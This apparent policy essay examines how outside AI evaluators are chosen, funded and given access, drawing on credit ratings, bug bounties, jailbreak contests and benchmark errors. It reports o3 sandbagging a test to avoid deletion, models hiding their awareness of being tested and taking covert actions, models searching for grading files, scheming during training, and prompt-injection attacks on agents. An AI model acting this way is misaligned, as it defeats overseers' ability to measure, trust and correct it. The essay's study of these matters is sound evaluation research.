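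Ratings rose where competition increased. When Fitch's share of an industry's ratings rose by 14 percentage points, the older agencies' ratings of companies rose by an average of 0.19 steps, equivalent to moving one company in five up a step, such as from A- to A. Controlling for each company's finances and other characteristics reduced the estimate to about one company in nine.

The ratings were also less informative. Investors normally demand higher interest on riskier bonds, so accurate ratings should be closely related to interest rates. This relationship was about a third weaker in industries where Fitch had a large share (the 75th percentile) than in those where it had a small share (the 25th).

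The difference in how well ratings predicted defaults was even larger. Where Fitch had a small share, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies rated investment grade. Where it had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. These ratios come from a simple comparison, and the sample had fewer than 200 defaults, but even after Becker and Milbourn controlled for the companies' accounts, ratings lost much of their predictive power where Fitch's share was large.

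They think the most likely explanation is reputation. Giving a customer an undeserved AAA brings in money now but may lose the agency business later, if investors stop trusting it. An agency that expects large profits for decades has a lot to lose. Competition reduces those future profits, which makes the quick gain more tempting. Defaults are rare and often come years after a rating, so the agency may not lose business over a bad rating for a long time.

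Shopping around for a lenient agency is also an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated nearly every corporate bond whether or not the company paid. A company could add a Fitch rating but could not get rid of the others. Becker and Milbourn also found that accounting figures predicted defaults equally well where Fitch was strong and where it was weak, so Fitch probably had not simply grown in industries where defaults were hard to predict.

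*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) challenged the first of these results. Industries differ in ways that researchers can't observe, and some of those differences may affect both Fitch's share and the ratings. After controlling for them, the paper found no relation between Fitch's share and how high ratings were. This is a serious objection to the claim that competition inflated ratings, but it doesn't directly answer the findings about interest rates and defaults, because ratings can become less informative without rising on average.

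Competition has also had better results in other markets. Becker and Milbourn cite Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, who found that ratings of insurance companies improved when Standard & Poor's became the second agency to issue them. They also cite Hong and Kacperczyk, who found benefits from competition among the analysts who advise investors on shares. Unlike corporate bond raters, those analysts earn their money indirectly from investors, not from the companies they study, and make short-term predictions that soon prove right or wrong.

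The case for limiting entry is therefore narrow. More competition may do harm when companies pay their examiners and mistakes take years to come to light. Even then, keeping the number of examiners small doesn't guarantee quality. Duflo and colleagues point out that recent American history gives little reason to trust even a very concentrated audit market without a regulator watching it. The evidence from mortgage ratings is inconclusive because Fitch already had a substantial share of that market early on.

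### Evaluators who take access instead of money

OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce, but it chose Transluce and will decide whether to invite it back. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine audit regimes in fields such as aviation, medical software and nuclear cybersecurity. It treats selection by the audited company as a conflict of interest in its own right, because an auditor may be lenient in the hope of being selected again. An unpaid evaluator that needs access for its research has a similar motive. The Gujarat experiment can't show how strong that motive is on its own, because the plants lost control of selection and payment at the same time.

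Stein and colleagues also treat access and independence as separate qualities that an evaluator needs. They recommend that public bodies participate directly in the evaluations most critical to safety, especially those requiring access to a model's internals, and that private evaluators do more of the rest under public oversight. Their cases describe how governments have divided the work but don't measure which division produced better audits.

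Refusing a company's money creates another problem if nobody else provides enough. Auditors in Gujarat skipped measurements partly because the going price for an audit didn't cover them. An honest AI evaluator with independent but inadequate funding could still run too few attempts, or stop before finding out what the model can do.

Backchecks are well suited to AI evaluation because they don't depend on payment. A second team could repeat a random sample of an evaluator's tests without telling the evaluator which ones. This would catch invented results, scoring errors and cheating that the first team overlooked. Backchecks would work less well as a basis for pay. Two technicians who measure the same chimney should get similar answers, but METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. An evaluator who lost money for disagreeing with the second team might learn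 to copy that team's assumptions.

Credit ratings show what can go wrong after a government recognises an evaluator. If a certificate brings legal protection, as California's Senate Bill 813 proposed, developers will want one even if nobody thinks it means much. Gujarat's plants reduced their pollution because the Board could cut off their electricity. The White House accord creates no comparable penalty, so a truthful report on a dangerous model might have much less effect than truthful reports did in Gujarat.

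The evidence from Fitch applies only partly to AI evaluators. Mistakes about catastrophic risk may take even longer to emerge than mistakes about bonds, and a company with many willing evaluators could choose the most lenient. This is a reason to be careful about how many evaluators a company may choose from. But a non-profit that earns nothing from the company has no future fees to lose to competitors, and a university group that no company selects or pays has no client to please. Becker and Milbourn's results give no reason to exclude such groups.

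## Whether restricting evaluators makes AI evaluations more accurate

A company that admits fewer evaluators can let each examine its models more closely, which should help them find more flaws, but fewer people are then looking. No published study appears to have compared the mistakes made by a few evaluators with deep access and by many with shallow access to the same model, so the evidence on depth and the evidence on breadth come from different sources.

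### What tests of a finished model miss

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do serious damage while its developer was still using it only internally, for example by running inside the company without permission or tampering with the training of its successor. An evaluator who receives the model a week before release is too late to prevent either.

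Some dangers depend on the company as much as on the model. If a company's monitoring system ignored half of what its AI agents did, an evaluator could question the model for months without finding out. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that reviewers with deep access have found previously unknown gaps in a company's internal monitoring.

Training can also remove the evidence an evaluator needs. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) deals with scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its aims or abilities from them. Tests of the finished model will miss a scheming model only if it never does anything plainly wrong while its developers have effective oversight, and if nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other circumstances.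 Signs of scheming may be easier to see before further training hides them.

Developers can hide those signs without meaning to. If they notice alarming reasoning in a half-trained model, they might train it on examples of more pleasant reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but after enough of them, the model's reasoning would look harmless even if its goals were the same. An outsider who saw only the finished model could not tell whether its goals had changed.

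Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine the training. They could test intermediate versions of the model to catch a tendency that appears and then vanishes. They could also inspect the training data and rewards to see whether the company had rewarded the model for scheming, and read a record of what the developers noticed and how they responded. Testing intermediate versions requires the least trust, because the company can run the evaluator's tests on its own machines and return the transcripts.

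Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. It also says that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge outside experiments, so nobody knows how to test for one correctly, even with perfect access. Apollo has an interest in the answer because it hopes to carry out these assessments itself. The argument about timing is stronger than the one about scheming because it applies to any danger that arises before release. AISI also favours testing at intervals, such as when a model in training overtakes the best previous model on general benchmarks, or when a released model gains a new tool.

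### Models that recognise a test

Every evaluation relies on the assumption that a model's behaviour in the test indicates how it will behave in use. *AI Testing Should Account for* (2025) warns that this assumption may fail with advanced systems, which could change their strategy because an evaluation exists. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell a test from real use.

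O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test that OpenAI and Apollo gave to OpenAI's o3 model, along with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. An evaluator who saw only the score would have concluded that the model knew little chemistry, and the same mistake in a test for dangerous knowledge would leave a flaw undetected.

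Evaluation awareness can also make a model look better behaved than it is. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's written reasoning partway through a task. Removing passages in which the model recognised a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Editing a model's reasoning might disturb its behaviour in other ways, but the two edits moved the rate in opposite directions, as we would expect if awareness were the cause. An evaluator who had only the 13.2% figure would have reported little more than half the rate measured after the passages were removed.

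Evaluators can check a model's writing for signs that it is aware of being evaluated, but these signs are becoming less reliable. In AISI tests cited by O'Brien, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs of unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words, so an evaluator who read only its written reasoning would have missed most of it.

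These percentages are not comparable, because a model may rarely consider whether it is being tested, even if it can identify a test when it does. Awareness can also grow during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported awareness rates of 1% to 2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Some models searched the computer for the file used to grade them.

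If evaluators can only send queries and read the replies, admitting more of them would do little to expose a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, because the model could mislead each new team in the same way.

### What deeper access adds

Apollo has argued since *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that evaluators need to look inside models. To address evaluation awareness, a model's awareness that it is being tested, Apollo now asks that evaluators be able to read the model's raw reasoning, train the model further and see its internal activity as it produces an answer. If a company can suppress this awareness by adjusting the model's internal activity, as Anthropic has done, Apollo thinks outside evaluators should be able to do the same. In general, it thinks outside evaluators should have whatever access the company's own evaluators relied on,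 unless the company can show that the outside evaluators don't need it.

Charnock and colleagues turned the many possible arrangements into three access levels, so that a company could state which one it had granted.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access Level 1 | Query it, read its reasoning and test versions without safeguards | Basic facts about training and internal test results, with more detail on safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
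| Access Level 2 | Also train it on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers | Also how the company ran its internal tests | A significant jump in capability |
| Access Level 3 | Also see and change its internal activity | Also detailed training data and full internal test reports | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the result |

They would allow more time for the highest level than the 20 business days in the European code of practice. They think companies could offer Level 2 now without much risk to security.

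Access to the probabilities available at Level 2 can reduce errors. Suppose a model would give a particular dangerous answer 2% of the time. An evaluator who asks the question 50 times has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of never seeing that answer. If the answer is short, an evaluator who can read the probability the model assigns to it could find the 2% almost immediately. Training the model on the evaluator's own data also helps, because it can bring out abilities that the company's safety training has suppressed but not removed.

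Deeper access can reduce false alarms too. An evaluator who knows which tools and safeguards the released product will have is less likely to report a danger that users could never encounter. An evaluator with more time can rerun a test that gave a surprising result before announcing it.

One kind of access often can't replace another. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, and evaluators who can only send queries may never find that input, even if the company gives them every document it has about the model. Detailed documents also help little if evaluators don't have time to read them.

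Much of the direct evidence that looking inside models helps find flaws comes from models with public weights and from companies' experiments on their own models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted full access to a closed model's internals. Deep access would probably help evaluators miss fewer flaws, but nobody can yet say how many fewer.

### Access is not evidence

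Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. The distinction between access and evidence matters because companies announce access, but an evaluator with access learns nothing about a model until they test a claim that could turn out to be false.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and why the test supports the claim. Suppose a company claims that its monitoring would catch an AI agent that tried to copy itself to an outside server. An embedded evaluator who reads the system's documentation uses a lot of access but learns only what the company intended the system to do. Another evaluator plants 20 imitation attempts and counts how many the system flags. If it flags all 20, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the system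 misses fewer than about 14% of attempts like these. This result supports the company's claim, but it doesn't show that the system would catch every such attempt, and it doesn't cover kinds of attempt that the evaluator didn't think of.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model that might subvert the developer's control: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that someone would notice if the model reasoned about it. Apollo Research is examining these four areas at OpenAI. Each claim needs different evidence, so a company could give outsiders excellent access to its training data and still leave them unable to judge the claim about internal use.

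Evaluators working inside a company can also lack the access they most need. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Charnock and colleagues, they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to delegate a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An official who heard only that independent experts had worked on site would probably have assumed the investigation was more thorough.

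Apollo Research concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack the access or resources they need, or if the company ignores their findings in its decisions. A company that justifies a short list of evaluators by saying it allows deeper evaluation should therefore be able to say which claims those evaluators can now test that they couldn't before.

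### Contests and bug bounties

The argument for allowing more evaluators is that different people try different things. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, says outside assessors can bring specialised expertise and fresh perspectives that internal teams lack. Open contests are a good test of this, since they admit people no company has selected.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a public contest in which participants tried to make AI agents break their rules. They submitted 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios, and more than 60,000 succeeded. A later contest tested indirect attacks, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made about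 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model failed at least once.

These totals show that the flaws were widespread, but not that finding them took a crowd. About one attempt in thirty succeeded in both contests, so a small team making a few hundred attempts would probably have found some too. A crowd should have a greater advantage in finding rare flaws.

Anthropic's tests of a new safeguard in early 2025 suggest that opening an evaluation to the public can reveal flaws that invited testers miss. The company first paid invited testers to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting a model to answer a set of forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours of work, 183 active participants failed to find one. Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for about a week. Of the 339 people who took part, four got through all eight levels,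 one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The comparison is imperfect because the public attacked a different version of the safeguard, which refused fewer harmless requests. But the result does show that testers varied widely in their ability to find this kind of flaw. A team of six picked at random from those 339 people would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of the successful four. A company that chooses its testers well can do better than random, though Anthropic had presumably tried to choose well the first time.

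Software companies have much longer experience with outside testers. Many run bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a security flaw. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of the bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Outsiders who claimed bounties found roughly a quarter of the flaws that each browser's developers fixed, at about the cost of employing one security researcher. *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?* (Maillart and colleagues, 2017) found that an individual's chance of discovering another flaw in the same program falls quickly. A company therefore gains a lot from attracting new testers, even if its existing ones are excellent.

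In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010) examined 166 scientific problems that companies' research laboratories had posted for outsiders to solve. More than 12,000 scientists took part. The further a problem lay from a scientist's own field, the more likely that scientist was to produce a winning solution.

The scientists chose which problems to attempt, and those from distant fields presumably had an idea they thought insiders had overlooked. The result therefore supports letting people volunteer, and a company cannot get the same effect by choosing a few outsiders it already knows. It does not show that a randomly chosen chemist is better than a biologist at biology.

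People can also check proposed solutions to chemistry problems and reports of browser flaws. A company can test a solution in its laboratory, and a programmer can reproduce a flaw, but checking takes time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026 after receiving a large number of bad ones, many written with AI. Only about one in twenty reports in 2025 described a real vulnerability. An AI company that invited the public to report dangerous behaviour without asking for reproducible evidence could expect the same problem.

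Company rules may also make it harder for members of the public to find flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, based on a review of seven companies' policies, notes that companies can restrict researchers' accounts and that many block certain requests. If outsiders find fewer flaws than insiders under those conditions, the restrictions may explain the difference, rather than the outsiders' ability.

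### Errors in crowd-written questions

Outsiders can also write the tests, though openness has a clearer drawback here. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark released by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in 2025, contains 2,500 very difficult questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics. No single team could have written expert questions on so many subjects.

FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in July 2025. It estimated that published research directly contradicted 29% of the official answers, plus or minus about four percentage points. The benchmark's organisers commissioned a review of a similar group of questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026) covered the whole benchmark. Its reviewers accepted about a quarter of the questions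 unchanged, revised nearly half, and could not settle the rest.

How the organisers selected questions helps explain the errors. They accepted a question only if leading AI models failed to answer it, and a question with a wrong official answer easily passes that filter because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong official answers. If the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950, the filter removes 760 and leaves 190. It removes almost none of the 50 bad questions, so their share rises from 5% to about 21%.

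A careful review would have removed many of the benchmark's errors, but the organisers did not require reviewers to verify an answer fully if doing so would take more than five minutes. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence against accepting contributions without proper checks than against accepting them from strangers. Errors can also survive careful curation by a small professional team, as METR found when it overhauled its own tasks.

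If the answer key to a test for dangerous knowledge were wrong on a fifth of the questions, a model that knew every correct answer would score about 80%, and an official might mistake the missing 20% for a sign of safety.

### Two strong evaluators or ten weaker ones

Some simple arithmetic shows what a company gives up when it picks a few very good evaluators over a larger, weaker group. If each of n evaluators independently catches a share p of the flaws, the share that at least one of them catches is:

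1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Two evaluators who each catch 50% of flaws therefore miss 25% together (0.5 × 0.5) and catch 75%. Ten evaluators who each catch 20% miss about 11% together (0.8 to the tenth power) and catch 89%. The same formula applies to false alarms. If each evaluator has a 5% chance of raising one on a sound model, the chance of at least one is about 10% with two evaluators and about 40% with ten.

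| | Two strong evaluators | Ten weaker evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that each one catches | 50% | 20% |
| Flaws that at least one catches | 75% | 89% |
| Chance of a false alarm on a sound model | 10% | 40% |

The choice between the pair and the group of ten depends on the cost of checking their warnings. If 200 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw, the pair catches 150 of the flaws and raises false alarms on 78 sound models, while the group of ten catches 179 and raises false alarms on 321. If each missed flaw costs $20 million, catching the 29 extra flaws saves $580 million. Catching them requires checking 272 more warnings, so the larger group is the better choice if each check costs less than about $2.1 million.

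An official could instead ignore any warning that only one of the ten evaluators raises. That would reduce the chance of a false alarm from 40% to 9%, but the group would catch only 62% of flaws, fewer than the pair would. Asking for proof is much better than counting votes. If an evaluator can supply a transcript that others can reproduce, one correct warning is enough, even if every other evaluator missed the flaw.

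All of this assumes that the evaluators work independently, and they may not. Suppose the two strong evaluators use the same method, which cannot reveal 30% of flaws, and each catches half of the rest. Together they would catch 75% of the remaining 70%, or 52.5% of all flaws. A third strong evaluator using the same method would raise this to 61%, but a much weaker one who caught only 20% of flaws would raise it to 62% if their method could reveal the flaws that the shared method cannot.

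A company would then catch slightly more flaws by admitting the weaker evaluator. An entry rule that ranks applicants by individual skill would instead admit the stronger one, particularly if the people judging applications favour the method they use themselves.

Teams that only query a model share a blind spot for evaluation awareness, the model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. One evaluator with access to the model's internals may contribute more than several additional teams without it. But specialists who all study the internals for signs of scheming may overlook how the model affects an anxious teenager. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the AI harms that most affect people.

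### When qualified evaluators disagree

The arithmetic also assumes that everyone would recognise a flaw once they saw it. That is reasonable when a model breaks into a network, but less so when evaluators have to judge whether its advice was good.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising together with a detailed scoring guide, then worked independently without knowing which model had written each response. They scored the responses from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and the severity of possible harm.

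The study measured the psychiatrists' agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the responses. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities. It was 0.269 for all the ratings together, so about 73% of the variation in them came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error.

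These low figures may exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because if most responses are of similar quality, even small differences of opinion will make up a large part of the variation in scores. Individual scores were typically about half a point from their average on a five-point scale, which is a smaller disagreement than the low figures suggest. But evaluators disagreed more on responses about suicide than on those about attention deficit disorder, where a mistake would usually matter less.

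The psychiatrists also disagreed in a consistent direction. When rating whether a response made the AI's limits clear, Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while Rater A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. Rater C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that Rater A gave a 4.

In interviews, Rater C said a response deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both positions are defensible, and more practice with the scoring guide probably would not have reconciled them.

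If a company had to score at least 3 on this quality before releasing a product, practically every response would pass with Rater A as the only evaluator, and at least 92% would fail with Rater C. The company could choose the result by choosing the psychiatrist, and could truthfully describe either one as a certified expert.

Adding more psychiatrists would help less with this disagreement than with missed flaws. The average of three ratings was more reliable than a single rating, with an intraclass correlation of 0.525, and the average of ten would be more reliable still. But a stable average isn't necessarily correct. If one psychiatrist rates a response 4 and another rates it 2, the average is 3, a score neither thought it deserved. An official would learn more from being told that the two experts apply different standards, and what those standards are.

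The study is good evidence that qualified people can disagree sharply and systematically about safety, and that allowing only one of them to evaluate a model hides the disagreement without settling it. But it included only three psychiatrists, so it cannot show how common such disagreements are in the profession, let alone among people who test models for cyberattacks. The psychiatrists also rated single replies, without the patient history they would normally rely on.

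### Which restrictions buy accuracy

Limiting deep access to a few evaluators can make evaluations more accurate if the company would otherwise give that access to nobody. A company might realistically withhold a model's internals from everyone because of security concerns. Accuracy improves because the few evaluators with access can run tests they otherwise couldn't, and this doesn't require the company to end ordinary query access for everyone else.

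Keeping test questions secret, as NIST does in its new evaluation programme, can also make results more accurate, because the answers to published questions can leak into training. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* argues for publishing tests, and points out that people trust NIST's new encryption standards because NIST developed them in the open. Encryption doesn't have the same leakage problem, and publishing a method invites attacks that reveal its weaknesses. Evaluators can get most of the benefit of openness by publishing their methods and a few sample questions while keeping the other questions private.

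Contributed questions need strict review, and reports of dangerous behaviour need evidence that others can reproduce. Both requirements exclude bad work regardless of who submits it. Accepting questions only from approved institutions would also exclude some bad work, but it would exclude specialists in obscure subjects who work elsewhere.

Minimum standards of skill are most useful where a finding is hard to check. If a tester posts a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, anyone with access to the model can try it, so the tester's qualifications hardly matter. But few people can repeat a study of a model's internal activity that concludes the model is not scheming, so a novice's mistake might go unnoticed for years.

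The case for restricting evaluators is weakest when it comes to who may query a model or report a flaw. Such limits reduce false alarms, but a company can also reduce them by requiring reproducible evidence. That would still let in outsiders who can find flaws that invited testers miss, as happened after 183 invited testers had failed.

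## What restriction costs: dependence, narrow expertise and fragile trust

When only a few evaluators are allowed to examine a model, they can miss flaws that other people would have found. They also depend on the companies they examine, because those companies decide who will be chosen next year.

### Staying on a company's good side

Outside evaluators depend on AI companies for access to private models. Companies grant this access voluntarily, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side."

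Depending on a company for access can influence an evaluator even if the company never makes a threat. Suppose an evaluator values next year's access at $2 million and thinks a harsh report would raise the chance of losing it by ten percentage points. For that evaluator, publishing the report has an expected cost of $200,000, even if the company would have invited it back anyway. Few evaluators would suppress a report for that, but they might soften a sentence, leave an ambiguous result out of the summary or pick a less awkward question next time. Readers would have trouble noticing any of these changes.

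Chan blamed the same dependence for poor working conditions. Some testers told Axios that they now got days with a model before its release instead of weeks. Researchers often shared one access point with other testers and quickly hit its usage caps. Chan's explanation is plausible, since evaluators may fear that complaining loudly about such limits will bring tighter ones. But companies were also racing to release models, and larger tests were using more computing power. Both would limit testing even if evaluators felt free to complain.

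OpenAI's written policy made few commitments that outsiders could hold it to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's promise to work with outside evaluators only if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". OpenAI scored 25% on commitments to let outsiders replicate its evaluations.

Conflict-of-interest rules do little about an evaluator's hopes of future work. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members are evaluation organisations, has an independence standard, AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In the paper's hypothetical example, an evaluator named Andy co-founded an AI company with his sister, gave her his shares and left to start an evaluation organisation. While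 he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. He worries that he will lose the job and any future invitation to evaluate unless his report is glowing. A stricter rule could forbid the job offer, but disclosure would not stop Andy wanting to be invited back as long as the company chooses its evaluators.

Anthropic says its evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from frontier developers, but it says on its website that they have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. These tokens are a product the companies sell. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that METR and Redwood Research used an estimated $400,000 of OpenAI credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The investigators warned that this could weaken their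 work. Credits are less tempting than cash because an evaluator can't spend them on salaries. But an evaluator that cannot do its research without a company's models and computing power depends on that company operationally.

METR's record is the best evidence that evaluators who depend on a developer can still be blunt about it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research, and wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR's staff desks in its offices. METR's November assessment then led to an embarrassing news story for Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, although its chief executive,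 Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown.

One well-known evaluator criticised a company and kept its access, but a company could drop a smaller evaluator with less controversy. Evaluators' dependence on companies is well documented, but self-censorship is an inference from their incentives, and nobody can count the findings that evaluators decided not to publish.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who work inside a company also depend on its employees' willingness to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."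 The company did not say what the information was.

Korbak reported being told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to a letter from the three researchers, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

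The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a real confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know. Companies need such rules, because inviting METR in doesn't entitle every employee to share whatever they like. But the three employees' former colleagues at OpenAI now know that people lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information, and outsiders, at least, can't tell what the three did wrong. An employee who is equally unsure will probably tell evaluators less.

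In their letter, the researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety at OpenAI. So far only the dismissals are established, and the people who fear this effect have a grievance. If they are right, embedded evaluation would be less accurate, but officials would see no change because the evaluators would have the same desks and access to documents.

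### A small circle of funders and specialists

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. System cards are the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks. Developers carried out 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outsiders carried out the other 166 or so, roughly two per system card.

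The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards, and some developers fund organisations that help evaluate their models. A small set of charitable, corporate and government sources provides much of the money. The funding was significantly more concentrated than it would have been if donors had picked evaluators at random.

The map leaves a lot out. Developers write the system cards and decide which evaluations to cite, so a test that a university group ran without an invitation may never appear. The researchers could also trace only the funding that organisations disclose. Epoch AI discloses more than most. Its list of paid work includes developing FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, for OpenAI, evaluating models for Google DeepMind and building a software benchmark for METR, but it says it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. A count of evaluations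 also doesn't measure how thorough each one was.

Restricted access probably makes funding more concentrated, because a donor has little reason to support a group that no company will admit. But there may be few donors who care about frontier AI, in which case wider access alone would not bring in new money. The map shows that many evaluators rely on the same few sources, so they could neglect the same subjects or run short of money at the same time. It doesn't show that any funder changed a result.

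Evaluators' expertise is also narrow. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a small number of specialised private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, which often concentrate on particular risks. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 reports that developers released with their models, along with 248 outside sources, for evidence on bias, privacy, environmental impact and effects on workers. It found that developers' reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial, and that their reporting on environmental impact was getting worse. Developers therefore do not make up for the evaluators' narrow focus, and admitting more specialists in catastrophic risk would not do so either.

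Some of the narrowness would remain even if companies admitted everyone. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that very few people can write test questions hard enough for the best models. They express a model's score as:

s = q + ξ + ε / B

Here s is the score, q is the model's true quality, ξ is a consistent bias (from leaked questions, for example), ε is random error and B is the validity of the test. If validity halves, the random error in the scores doubles. Validity falls as models improve, because a question can separate two models only if its difficulty is close to their ability. Both models will always get a much easier question right and a much harder one wrong. The useful questions are therefore near the limit of what models can do, and each new one costs more than the last.

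Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked the company for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million.

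Esposito and Zhang support their claim of scarcity with data on more than a thousand professionals from micro1, a hiring platform. They argue from a formal model and do not measure how fast tests wear out. If they are right, companies should hesitate to turn away a specialist who lacks the usual affiliation, since there may be nobody to replace that person. Whoever controls the few remaining good questions also gains power over what the public believes about AI progress.

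### The attack on METR's ties

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators "such as METR" continuing access much like an employee's. Within days, Barrabi (2026), in the New York Post article *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists*, called METR's staff "woke elitists" and traced the organization's roots to effective altruism. The article also noted that the movement's followers had included Sam Bankman-Fried, an early investor in Anthropic who went to prison for fraud. The following week, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared evaluators to a "censorship industry" and criticized METR for its chief executive's views on open borders, which have no bearing on the ability to measure what a model does.

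Other critics pointed to real conflicts of interest. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, as Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. An Anthropic employee had also just left the company to work at METR.

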